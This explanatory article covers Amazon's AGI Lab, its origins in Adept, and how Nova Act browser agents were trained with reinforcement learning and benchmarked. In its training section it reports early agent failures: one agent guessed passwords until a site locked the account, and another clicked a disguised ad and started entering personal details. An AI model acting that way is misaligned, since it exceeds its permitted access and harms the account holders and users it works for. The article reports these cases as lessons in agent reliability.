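# What became of the agent research of Amazon's AGI Lab after the lab closed in 2026

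## What was Amazon's AGI Lab?

Amazon's AGI Lab was a research team in San Francisco that built AI systems to operate software much as office workers do, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Amazon closed the lab in July 2026 but still sells its main product, Nova Act, through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to a report at the time by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, its new main model, for software engineering and agent work (Amazon, 2026). The model handles only text, according to *Ergo*, a page in TrustList's software directory.

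AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most of what a human mind can. The lab's daily work was much narrower and mostly involved websites.

### Agents that work through the screen

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions and checking the result of each. To rent a car in Denver for the weekend, an agent types the pick-up location into a rental site, chooses the right branch from a list, sets two dates in a calendar, presses the search button, compares the cars that come up, declines the extra insurance and pays. A chatbot can explain which site to visit and what to enter there, but the person still has to make the booking.

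Such an agent runs a model, the trained part of the system, in a loop. The model receives the goal ("a mid-size car, Friday noon to Sunday evening") and the current state of the page, and it returns one action, such as a click on the search button. Ordinary software performs the click. The model then receives the updated page, and the loop repeats until the booking is complete or the agent stops. AWS lists travel bookings, from search to payment, among the jobs developers can give Nova Act. The car rental company Hertz used Nova Act to test its own reservation process, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

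This is hard because the task takes many steps. Suppose the booking takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it completes about 82% of bookings (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes about 36%. An agent that checks the page after each click can do better, because it may catch a wrong date and correct it. Still, an agent that does well on single clicks can fail too many whole tasks to be useful. *Building AI agents that actually work*, the lab's post on Nova Act, cites user research in which reliability was the critical factor holding back wider adoption.

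A program can also book a car without clicking anything if the rental company offers an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. This is usually quicker and less fragile, but plenty of business software has no API, or has one that covers only part of what the screen offers. The alternative is computer use, in which an agent operates software through the interface that people use. Its great advantage is that it needs no cooperation from whoever made the software, but the agent has to cope with pop-ups, redesigned pages and calendars that each work a little differently.

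A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. It could book a car on a rental company's site but could not reorganise a folder of files on the desktop. Nova Act is a browser agent, which AWS describes as a system trained to act for a person within a web browser, with some extension beyond it. The restriction is less limiting than it may seem, because so much office software now runs in a browser.

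A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model meant to compete with the most capable ones available. It may write code, answer legal questions and summarise reports, and developers can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. The lab's approach was more specialised. AWS tells developers that Nova Act combines a custom model with the software that directs it and the software that controls the browser, and that Amazon trained these parts together. Closing the specialist team to concentrate on a frontier model could mean that Amazon was giving up on computer use, or that it expected the general model to learn the same skill. The closure alone does not show which.

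### Adept and the 2024 deal

The lab's central idea came from Adept, a San Francisco startup. In April 2022 Adept announced that it had raised $65 million and planned to train a model that could use all the software that people use. Its chief executive, David Luan, had led Google's large-model programme and before that had run engineering at OpenAI. His co-founders Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar were among the inventors of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The founders complained that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote well but could not do anything. Luan argued in the announcement that general intelligence "requires Transformers that can act".

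Luan told Fortune (2022) that the product was intended to be a "universal teammate" that people could ask to do anything they would ask of a colleague without shame. In the early demonstration, a user typed a request for the name and population of every country, and the software fetched the data from a database.

Adept's first large model followed in September. *ACT-1* (2022) showed a Transformer connected to Chrome through an extension. At each step the model received a rendering of the visible part of the page, in a format Adept designed to work across websites. It could then act on the elements shown by clicking, typing or scrolling. Browser agents today run recognisably the same loop. In one example, a one-sentence request replaced what might ordinarily take more than ten clicks in Salesforce, the sales-management software. In others, the model worked in spreadsheets, combined several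 programs, or went online to look up a fact it lacked. The evidence of how well it worked was thin, because Adept published only a handful of sped-up videos, with no success rates. Adept also acknowledged that the system could be made much faster.

The same post helps to explain why a team working on web forms ended up with "AGI" in its name. Adept's staff thought the clearest way to think about general intelligence was as a system able to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". That definition leaves out everything people do away from a computer, but under it, software that could use Salesforce competently would be a step towards general intelligence as well as a commercial product.

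Investors put another $350 million into Adept in March 2023, at a reported valuation of $1 billion. Vaswani and Parmar left to start a different company. By mid-2024 Adept had trial customers and, according to a company statement that Neowin reproduced, was automating work processes of up to dozens of steps. When Adept's leaders announced the deal with Amazon in June 2024, they wrote that building both foundation models (large general models that serve as the base for many products) and an enterprise product would have meant spending much of the company's attention on raising money.

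For its part, Amazon wanted to shake off a perception that it was playing catch-up in AI, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Much of its success in AI came from renting data centres to companies such as Anthropic. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) described this role as profitable but on the sidelines of model development.

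Amazon hired Luan and four other Adept co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot, along with other staff, GeekWire reported. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models (which work with images as well as text) and a few datasets. Adept remained an independent company under a new chief executive, Zach Brock, and could still use the same technology or license it to others, so the deal was not an acquisition, although some later accounts call it one. Microsoft had made a similar arrangement with the startup Inflection a few months earlier, and the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating whether Microsoft had structured that deal to avoid a merger review.

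Amazon hired most of Adept's employees, but the exact number is unclear. GeekWire put Adept's workforce at around 100, based on LinkedIn, and Amazon told the site that about 20 would stay at Adept. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Amazon hired two thirds of the workforce. These figures are consistent if about a dozen employees neither joined Amazon nor stayed at Adept. If everyone did one or the other, the 20 who stayed were the remaining third, which would mean Adept had only about 60 employees and the LinkedIn count was far too high.

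Rohit Prasad, the executive in charge of Amazon's AGI organization, told staff in a memo that Luan would report to him as head of a team called AGI Autonomy. GeekWire printed the memo in full. Most of the newcomers would work under Luan, though a few product designers would join Amazon's devices division. Luan also took over an existing Amazon group, the Automations team, which used foundation models to automate work "in virtual and physical environments". Prasad expected the licence to speed up Amazon's plans for agents that automate software workflows. The group took the name AGI Lab about six months later.

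### The founding in December 2024

Luan announced the new lab with Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Abbeel had joined Amazon earlier in 2024 through a deal much like Adept's, in which Amazon licensed technology from his robotics startup, Covariant, and hired its team. Luan headed the lab. Abbeel had a looser role, and The Decoder's *Amazon opens new AI agent research lab in San Francisco* described the lab as working closely with him. He now runs Frontier Model Research, the group that built Ergo.

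In Amazon's founding post, the two men said the lab would initially focus on "new foundational capabilities" for useful agents that can act in the digital and physical worlds. Their research bets included enabling agents to perform real-world actions, learn from human feedback, correct their own course and infer what a person is trying to achieve. In the rental-car example, an agent might infer that a traveller whose flight lands at 11 p.m. needs a branch that is still open then, even if the request did not mention it.

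Luan and Abbeel were most excited about combining large language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards the behaviour that scores well. This lets a language model practise tasks it has only read about, such as booking a rental car. They also wanted to work on learned world models, which predict what will happen after an action, and on extending agents from software to physical settings.

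The ambition to build agents that act in the physical world suited the people involved, since Abbeel's background was in robots and the Automations team already dealt with physical work. When Amazon introduced Nova Act in 2025, it still defined agents as systems that act in both digital and physical environments, and gave "organizing a wedding" as an example of what they might one day do, as Data Phoenix noted. Nova Act clicked buttons and filled in forms, which covered only part of the digital side of the lab's founding aim.

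Luan and Abbeel wanted the lab to run like a startup with Amazon's resources. They planned to keep the team small so that each researcher had as much computing power as possible, and they promised to support high-risk research for the long term. They wanted to hire a few dozen people and invited applications from physicists, mathematicians and people in quantitative finance, whatever their level of experience.

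### A small lab in a large organization

The lab began with several dozen people from Adept and grew to a peak of about 80, according to GeekWire, which cited the news site The Information. More than a dozen of the Adept hires, including Luan, had left before the lab closed.

The lab was part of the AGI organization, Amazon's much larger division for building AI models. Amazon set up the organization in 2023 under Prasad, who had long run the Alexa voice assistant, according to Li Jia on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Its best-known products were the Nova models, a family of general models for text, images and video that came out in the month the lab was founded. On its recruitment page, Amazon offered candidates a choice within the organization between the teams behind Nova and the San Francisco lab. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon rolls out Nova Act for AI browser agents* (2025) also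 placed the lab inside the AGI organization and credited the lab with Nova Act.

The name "AGI Lab" sounds like the place where Amazon did all its work on general AI, and press coverage of the 2026 cuts added to the confusion. A passage that a user reposted on the forum site Lemmy, under the title *OpenAI has ChatGPT, Anthropic has Claude, Google has Gemini*, describes the lab as an 80-person site specialising in artificial general intelligence, without mentioning agents or browsers. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, covered all the changes under a headline about one division, which makes it hard to tell the end of a small agent team from a broad retreat from model-building at Amazon.

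Nova Act came out of the lab, while the wider organization introduced the Nova family. In *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, Constantin (2026) reported that Amazon stopped developing Nova Premier, Nova Omni, Nova Reel and Nova Canvas in the summer of 2026. Amazon kept Nova Act available, but the shared brand makes it easy to assume that the lab's work ended with those four models.

The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* is more careful on this point and lists the layoffs in the AGI division and the closure of the lab separately, although it also describes Amazon as "acquiring" Adept. The distinction matters for the agent research because the job cuts across the AGI organization may not have affected anyone who worked on browser agents, and a model that Amazon dropped from the Nova range may not have contained any of the lab's work.

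The larger organization seems to have outlasted the lab, at least in name. In July 2026, Li described the organization as fading from the scene after changes in management and structure. But on 3 December, two days after Ergo's release, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) still identified Peter DeSantis as the senior vice-president leading AWS's artificial general intelligence unit.

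## How did the lab teach an agent to use a computer?

The lab trained Nova Act largely by building copies of websites, having a model attempt tasks in them repeatedly, and adjusting the model towards the attempts that succeeded. One run of the finished product shows which parts of a task the model had to learn and which parts ordinary software could handle.

### One run, step by step

A developer starts a run with a short Python program. The first example in Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the guide to the developer kit, opens a mock space-travel site and uses the `act()` command to request flights from Boston to Wolf on 22 February. Each `act()` command consists of several steps. AWS's *What is Amazon Nova Act?* defines a step as one cycle in which the model observes the page and takes an action.

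The developer kit opens Chrome and captures the page. In the talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), one of the lab's researchers, described two kinds of observation: a screenshot and the document object model (DOM), the browser's structured record of the text, buttons and fields on the page. A screenshot omits whatever lies further down the page, and the DOM can omit words that are part of an image. In one of Mishra's examples from early training, an advertisement contained a "Submit" button much like the real one. The label marking the advertisement as sponsored was inside an image, so it did not appear in the DOM observation. The agent clicked the advertisement, landed on another website and started filling in personal details.

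Next, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and chooses an action. Amazon's *Scaling agent reasoning with variations* gives an example from a search for hotels in Westby, Wisconsin. The model writes that the destination field now contains text and a list of suggestions has opened, so it should click the first one. Its output ends with a click command and the coordinates of a box on the screen.

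The model runs on Amazon's servers. The service sends the customer's program a request that names a browser action and its inputs, in the format set out in AWS's *Call*. The developer kit performs the action through Playwright, a software library for controlling browsers, and returns the result. According to AWS's *InvokeActStep*, the service then processes the result and sends further requests if the task needs them. In the training set-up that Mishra described, the model receives a new screenshot after every action, so it can compare the page before and after and judge whether the action had the intended effect.

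A run normally ends when the model marks the task as complete or impossible. Ordinary code can end it sooner. By default, the developer kit stops a run after 30 steps, and a developer can add a function that checks the web address after each observation and blocks the agent if it is on a forbidden site. A run can also end normally with the wrong result, such as a flight search that shows the wrong flights. To catch that, the developer has to write a separate check, such as comparing the date on the results page with the date requested.

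Developers can also move work from the model to ordinary code. Amazon advises them to have the model click on a password field and then let Playwright type the password, which keeps it out of the model's instructions. (The password may still end up in a screenshot if the page displays it.)

### Why developers split a job into short commands

When Nova Act came out in 2025, AWS told developers that even the best agent models were not reliable enough to do a whole job from one prompt. To book a well-rated hotel in Houston for under $100, a developer was supposed to write separate commands for searching, sorting by customer review, choosing the first hotel within budget and filling in the guest's details.

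By August 2026 Amazon had loosened its advice and recommended a single command for the hotel booking, provided that the command specified the dates, budget, beds and stopping point. It advised developers to split the job if it also included a rental car and a restaurant, or if the agent could not complete it consistently. Amazon had also dropped a warning that `act()` was "unreliable with high-level prompts". These changes suggest that the model had become better at longer tasks, although Amazon still found it most reliable on tasks of fewer than 30 steps.

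The reason for the caution is that small error rates compound, as in the rental-car example. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, an agent needs a per-step success rate of 0.9^(1/20), about 99.5%, or one error in roughly 190 steps. Web tasks can run to hundreds of steps, according to Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, and at that length the requirement is much stricter.

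| Steps in the task | Tasks completed at 95% per step | Tasks completed at 99% per step | Per-step rate needed to complete 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 99.65% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 13% | 99.95% |

Splitting a job into commands improves these odds because the developer's code can check the result of each command and repeat any that failed. Without those retries, splitting would not help, since four commands of five steps are still 20 steps. At 95% per step, a five-step command succeeds 77% of the time. Allowing one retry per command raises that to about 95%, and all four commands then succeed about 81% of the time instead of 36%. This assumes that the code detects every failure and that repeating a command does no harm. That is true of a search, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

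The formula also assumes that errors are independent and permanent, which real ones often are not. If an agent with a 95% per-step success rate notices and repairs four out of every five errors, it does as well as one with a 99% rate. But an agent that cannot operate a particular calendar may fail at it on every retry. One error can also lead to worse ones. In another of Mishra's early examples, an agent entered an expense correctly but then reached a sign-in page because its session had expired. It guessed passwords until the site blocked the account.

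### Practice on copied websites

The agent practiced through reinforcement learning (RL), the method that had most excited Luan and Abbeel when they founded the lab. The lab built this practice around simulated web environments, which Amazon calls "gyms". They are working copies of tools such as travel sites, project management software and customer databases.

Amazon explained that a half-trained agent clicks at random and could delete data or buy $5,000 items on a live website. Live sites also change without notice, so a correct sequence of clicks can be wrong the next day. On a copy of a site, the lab controls the changes and no real customer loses anything.

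A copy also lets the lab check whether the agent succeeded by inspecting the database behind the page. In Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*, every task has a specification of the required end state, the changes that may produce it and the changes that must never occur. For "send an e-mail", the agent earns its reward only if exactly one new e-mail record exists and no unrelated record has changed. Checking only the screen would be less reliable, because a drop-down menu can show a new choice before the server has recorded it.

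The checker has to be right because the model learns whatever the checker rewards. If it marks unpaid bills as paid, training will favour attempts that leave bills unpaid. The tasks also have to be specific. Amazon rejected "Buy a shirt" as too vague and preferred a request for the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M, which forces the agent to search, filter and compare prices over several pages of results. The lab also gave its copies of websites many products, customers and layouts so that the model wouldn't memorise one version of a site.

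In January 2026 Amazon said its collection of gyms had thousands of tasks in dozens of kinds of application. A group that includes Alibaba's Qwen team released an open dataset with more tasks, 32,122 in 110 environments, all with automatic checks (Wang, Lu and colleagues, *CUA-Gym*). Jason Laster, who led the lab's work on gyms, argued that accurate copies of real interfaces, with all their quirks, matter more than thousands of basic ones, according to PodRocket's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster*. Outsiders cannot easily compare the two collections because Amazon released a cleaned-up set of demonstration sites rather than the gyms it trained on.

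Mishra wanted the copies to include more of what goes wrong in real use, such as slow pages, pop-ups, moving layouts and expired sessions. Engineers ordinarily restart a training run when it hits a technical error. He proposed passing the error to the agent, which would have to refresh the page, go back, wait or ask the user for help. He also wanted to score dangerous actions during the task, so that submitting an expense form correctly could not make up for guessing passwords. In a later run of the expense task, the agent picked the genuine button, recognised the sign-in page and handed control to a simulated user, then resumed after the user signed in. This was a single demonstration, with no success rate given, but it shows the kind of recovery that would let an agent succeed more often than the *pⁿ* formula predicts.

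### What joint training means

Amazon attributed much of Nova Act's reliability to joint training. It said the lab trained the model, the developer kit, the orchestrator (the software that runs the loop) and the browser controllers "as a single unified system", whereas other companies combined separate parts.

Training the model and the developer kit together most likely means that the model practised with the same orchestrator and controllers that customers would use, because RL adjusts a model's numerical parameters and the kit is Python code with no such parameters. The model could then learn how the controller carries out a click, how soon the next screenshot arrives and what an error looks like. A model trained separately would first encounter these in use. Engineers could also fix the code when training exposed a fault. This would be a sensible way to build an agent, but Amazon's announcement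 did not compare the same model with and without joint training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The agent's model is a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, a general model that takes in text, images and video and produces text. In Amazon's technical report on the Nova 2 family, the standard Nova 2 Lite scored 83.3% on ScreenSpot, a test of grounding (finding the exact place on a screen that an instruction refers to). A model that missed one target in six would rarely get through a 20-step task, so the specialised training had a lot of room to improve it.

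Training can introduce a mismatch of its own. Large RL systems often use one program to run the agent's attempts and another to update the model, and the two may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same action. Over a long task these differences compound. If they amount to 0.1% in the same direction for each of 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces), the probability of the whole sequence is off by a factor of about 2.7. Amazon recommended using the same numerical precision in both programs and then correcting for what remains by importance sampling. This weights each attempt by the ratio of the two probabilities:

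*w* = (probability under the model being updated) / (probability under the model that made the attempt)

A few attempts can have weights large enough to destabilise training. Engineers may cap *w* to prevent this, but the cap introduces some bias.

### Learning from recordings of people

The main alternative to practice is imitation. A person books a hotel, for example, while software records each screenshot and click, and the model learns to predict the person's next action. This teaches the basics quickly, but good recordings are expensive and cover only some of the possible routes. They may also contain few mistakes, which leaves the model with few examples of how to recover from its own. When Nova Act launched in March 2025, Amazon already argued that agents for complex tasks needed RL in many environments, not only simple demonstrations.

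Independent evidence that practice can produce better decisions comes from a much simpler setting, household tasks described in text. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) compared an agent trained by imitation with one trained by RL on these tasks. An agent might look better just because it gets itself into easier situations, so the researchers started both agents from copies of the same 115 situations, with two actions left to finish. The RL agent finished 95.7% of the tasks and the imitation agent 56.5%. The RL agent finished every task the imitation agent did, plus 45 others. In one case, both agents were holding a pencil that belonged on a shelf. The imitation agent used its first action to look around, while the RL agent walked to the shelf and put the pencil down. A web page is much harder to read than a short text description, so the gap in computer use could be quite different.

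The lab kept using recordings, and in December 2025 Amazon described a way to get many training examples from each one without paying people to make more. Amazon called the method structured variations and said its production systems used it. The model replays a person's recorded actions but writes new reasoning for each step, based on the screenshot and its own earlier reasoning. In one version, it might explain a click as part of a longer plan, and in another as a check on whether the last action worked. Software generates several candidates and keeps only those that stay coherent and complete the task.

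The lab also asked some annotators to talk through difficult tasks, including their small mistakes and corrections, and used the recordings as examples of good reasoning. Amazon said the method brought "measurable improvements" in reliability but described them in general terms. Because the actions are fixed, the model never reaches a page that the person did not visit, so it needs the gyms to practise recovering from its own mistakes.

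### Tasks the model never solves

Unlike imitation, practice works poorly when the model fails every attempt at a task. Every attempt then scores zero, so the training program can't distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones.

The algorithm GRPO, which Mishra named as one option for this kind of training, makes the problem easy to see. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. In simplified form, the adjustment for attempt *i* depends on

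*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *r̄*

where *rᵢ* is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average. If all the attempts fail, every *Aᵢ* is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if they all succeed. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of *s*, the variance of the rewards is *s*(1 − *s*). This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 at 5%. Tasks that the model solves about half the time therefore offer the most contrast to learn from.

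Chakraborty's talk for Amazon at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, was titled *AGI Lab, Boosting RL Solvability*, which suggests that it addressed this problem. The published abstract is an advertisement for the Nova range and contains no method or result. "Solvability" presumably means whether the model can solve a training task at least occasionally, but the abstract does not define it.

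The lab's training recipe from April 2026 comes closest to a published remedy. Amazon described tasks with no successes as "pure noise" and built a sampler that selects tasks based on the model's recent success rate on each one. It gave success rates of about 30% to 70% as an example of a good target. A task that was impossible at first can enter that range as the model improves. Amazon also recommended partial credit for reaching milestones, such as finding the right customer's record before changing the address. The recipe includes no figures for how much either measure helped.

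In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several remedies on a much simpler problem, searching for a path through a graph. More frequent rewards, incentives for varied answers and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps all failed when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually enabled the model to solve the hard problem, without any change to the RL algorithm.

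This result supports the lab's emphasis on choosing tasks of the right difficulty. It casts some doubt on partial credit as a remedy, though a milestone in a web task may give the model more useful information than the rewards in the graph experiment did. A sampler can save computing time by setting impossible tasks aside, but the result also shows that those tasks become solvable only if the collection contains easier tasks that teach the missing skills.

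Partial failures cause a different problem. If an agent finds the right hotel and opens the right room but enters the wrong date, training that discourages everything in the failed attempt also discourages the good navigation at the start. Partial credit can reduce this effect. Amazon also recommended adjusting the calculation so that long failed attempts do not count more than short ones just because they contain more text.

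### Reasoning while clicking

The lab published much of this research as blog posts. The ten latest items in its news feed (Amazon, 2026), dated 2 December 2025 to 27 May 2026, are all posts rather than research papers. They explain the methods clearly enough but contain few numbers.

Amazon's *Portable Reasoning*, from April 2026, gives the fullest account of an experiment. The researchers took questions from standard tests, such as the mathematics collections MATH and GSM8K, and put them into web pages. The agent had to read the question from the page, click on a box and type the answer. In another version, the researchers also put the question in the agent's instructions, to find out whether it was failing only because it misread the page.

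The model did much worse on the web pages than on the same questions as plain text, and on GSM8K its performance "collapsed". It tended to write that it could see a box and would type the answer there, without working the answer out. The researchers then trained it with RL on a few thousand of the mathematics pages, rewarding only correct submissions. About one pass through the questions closed most of the gap. Results also improved on web versions of questions about history, law and medicine, so the model had apparently learned something more general than mathematics. Amazon gave no scores for these results.

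The lab then added a phase of reasoning practice before the RL on web tasks, using competition mathematics, short programming problems and questions about charts and tables. These are cheap to produce and easy to check. An agent trained this way was better at counting the reviews that contained a particular word than one trained only on web tasks, which scrolled aimlessly and ended with an error. Amazon reported a similar effect from adding mathematics and coding data without any web tasks. The model became more likely to work out that a list of reviews might be under "Marketing" and then "User Content", instead of scrolling and giving up.

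All of these methods depend on tasks with answers that software can check, and a lot of office work can't be checked that way. Barth (2026) pointed out in *Perception Agents* that no automatic test can establish whether a report was well received or a design suits a brand. She called the problem of making agents reliable on such work "still wide open".

The lab's last post in the feed, *Introducing the perception agent harness with annotation and verification*, offered a partial answer for one kind of work, building web applications. Its open-source tools let an agent inspect an application it has just written. Ordinary code first measures the page and can catch a button that is two pixels out of place. The agent then clicks through the application as a human tester would. The measurements are as dependable as any other code, but the second check relies on the agent's own judgement, and an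 agent that wrongly believes it has finished a booking could also wrongly believe that its own software works.

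## What did the lab release, and how well did it work?

The lab's main product, Nova Act, started in March 2025 as an experimental kit for developers and became a paid AWS service that December. Amazon reported that it was about 90% reliable in early customers' work. Nova Act completed 63.5% of whole tasks in an outside record of results, close to the general models of the time but behind several of them.

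### From research preview to paid service

Amazon opened the research preview to US customers with an Amazon account. They could download the developer kit and build agents on an early version of the model. Amazon gave no price in the launch announcement. In GeekWire's *Amazon unveils Nova Act, moving further into the AI agent race*, Luan described the release as "a way to engage developers". Developers could run an agent without a visible browser window or on a schedule. In one of Amazon's demonstrations, an agent ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday.

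Rivals already had similar tools. Anthropic had released Computer Use in autumn 2024, Google DeepMind had shown Project Mariner that December, and OpenAI had launched Operator in January 2025. In TechTarget's *Amazon aims at AI agents with Nova Act for browser use*, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran saw little difference between Nova Act and the others, but he thought Amazon's standing with developers would help it.

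The lab first connected Nova Act to AWS in July 2025. Around then, selected customers could use their AWS logins, keep records in Amazon's S3 storage and run agents in a browser that AWS hosted. According to Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*, the lab had also moved from date pickers and drop-down lists to longer forms, and the agent had become better at recovering from mistakes.

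Nova Act became generally available on 2 December 2025, with the custom Nova 2 Lite model. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* announced a web playground for trying an agent without writing code, and a console that showed the reasoning, actions and screenshots from each run. Developers could also have the agent ask a person for help. In a preview feature, it could use tools outside the browser, for example to read test cases from the project-tracking program Jira. The service ran only in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

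Amazon also began to charge by the hour. Elan Dekel, the lab's head of product for Nova Act, told SiliconANGLE that customers would pay for the time an agent was active, instead of for each request or the amount of text processed. In late July 2026 AWS charged $4.75 per agent hour. It billed agents working in parallel separately, but didn't charge for time spent waiting for a person. At that price, a three-minute booking costs about 24 cents. If one run in ten fails and the developer repeats it, the average rises to about 26 cents per completed booking, plus the cost of detecting the failure. Developers could still experiment for free with an API key, which, according to Amazon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, also offered previews of new model versions.

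The paid service looked much the same in July 2026 as it had in December. AWS's product page still described a custom Nova 2 Lite model and quoted the same customers, and AWS still listed the service only in its Northern Virginia region.

### Scores for finding a button

The scores Amazon published at launch were for grounding, tested with instructions such as "set font size to 50". Amazon compared Nova Act with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CUA, the OpenAI model behind Operator.

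| Test (March 2025) | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web, text elements | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web, icons and other visual elements | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web, mixed elements | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Amazon ran all of these tests itself, generally with simple prompts, and acknowledged better prompts might be possible. It described Nova Act as best in class on ScreenSpot and GroundUI Web, but Nova Act came last of the three on GroundUI.

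Finding a button is much easier than finishing a task. In a grounding test, an agent only has to find one specified element in a fixed screenshot. An agent booking a hotel has to decide what to click while keeping track of the dates and budget, and every click changes what it sees next. For this reason, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, treats grounding and completing whole tasks as separate abilities and tests each one. Even if finding the right element were the only difficulty, an agent that succeeded 93.9% of the time would get through 20 clicks without a miss only 28% of the time.

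Amazon also said at launch that the best models completed only 30% to 60% of whole tasks in a browser. It gave no such figure for Nova Act, but reported a score of more than 90% on Amazon's internal tests of awkward components such as date pickers, drop-down lists and pop-ups.

### What "90% reliability" counted

Luan explained the lab's focus on reliability in VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act*. If an agent deleted your database one time in ten when asked to update a Salesforce record, he said, you would probably never use it again. By December, Amazon's main claim for Nova Act was 90% reliability. That is still one failure in ten, though most failures are presumably much less destructive than deleting a database.

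Amazon worded its claim of over 90% reliability in several ways. AWS promised "over 90% task reliability at scale", which sounds like a general property of the product. Amazon's main announcement limited the claim to "early customer workflows". A member of the lab made the narrowest claim in a talk at AWS's annual conference, saying that early customers were seeing upwards of 90% on the workflows they were deploying in production. Kazuya transcribed the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

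Because of that last condition, the figure is a reasonable guide to what a customer can reach after careful selection and tuning, but a poor guide to how Nova Act will do on a new task. If a company tried ten jobs, dropped the six that went badly, and spent a few weeks improving the instructions for the other four, only those four would count. Amazon didn't publish the number of customers, workflows or runs behind the figure.

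*Amazon Nova Act*, AWS's guide to the responsible use of the service, defines success strictly. The agent must complete the workflow as instructed, without errors that a person has to fix, and the process must meet standards for safety, fairness and reliability. But AWS doesn't connect this definition to the 90% claim, and customers may have counted successes differently.

AWS typically averages Nova Act's evaluation scores over five runs, and an average can hide whether failures are spread across all tasks or limited to a few. If every task works nine times out of ten, the average is 90%, but a given task has only a 59% chance of working five times in a row (0.9⁵). The average is also 90% if nine out of ten tasks always work and the tenth never does, but then a customer could drop the tenth and rely on the rest.

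Whether 90% reliability is enough depends on the job. The speaker from the lab argued that "an agent that is 50% reliable is 0% useful". Later in the same session, an engineer from Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, said software testing needed reliability closer to 100%. A team that runs 200 tests with a 90% reliable agent can expect about 20 wrong results each time, which someone has to investigate.

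### Whole tasks on copied websites

Amazon also claimed that Nova Act beat other models on two tests of whole tasks: WorkArena L1, which covers basic jobs in business software, and REAL, which uses copies of popular websites. REAL comes from AGI Inc., a company separate from Amazon. A task counts as a success only if every automatic check on the result passes.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* collects results for 233 of these tasks, which provide a check on Amazon's claim. A model labelled "nova-act-v1.0" ranks eighth.

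| System | Share of attempted REAL tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% |
| Anthropic computer use | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% |
| Nova Act 1.0 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 31.2% |

This is at odds with the lab's conference talk, which said that Nova Act outperformed much larger models such as Claude Sonnet. But the ranking is unreliable too. Some results are missing, so the systems did not all face the same tasks, and the lab doesn't identify who ran each test. The ranking also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning twice, once at 71.8% and once at 41.1%. The lower score matches the one in AGI Inc.'s *Introducing REAL Bench*. The 30-point gap between these two entries is much larger than the 11-point gap between Nova Act and the leader. Nova Act was probably competitive with the general models of 2025, but its exact place among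 them is uncertain.

The REAL results also show that a grounding score can be a poor guide to performance on whole tasks. In its technical report on Nova 2, Amazon measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 44.7% on ScreenSpot and GPT-5 at 31.0%, far below its own models. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both completed more than 60% of tasks on REAL. One likely explanation is that a web agent can often select a button by its label in the page's code, without pointing to it on a picture.

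REAL may also have suited Nova Act, because the lab trained it on copied websites with automatic checks. An agent's scores on REAL and on live sites can differ widely. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested six agents, not including Nova Act, on live sites, with people judging the results. Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while the other four managed around 30%. On the easy tasks alone, Claude reached 90.4% and Operator 83.1%. On REAL, AGI Inc. gave OpenAI's CUA, the model behind Operator, a score of only 7.1%.

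### How rivals compared in 2026

Those 2025 scores are now out of date. In late July 2026 Steel.dev, which tracks results across many tests, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% on OSWorld, a test of whole tasks in desktop software. The best result on its successor, OSWorld 2.0, was 62.6%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have been released since, so the records may now be higher. OSWorld is a poor match for Nova Act, which works inside a browser, but the scores show how much general models had improved by the time Amazon closed the lab.

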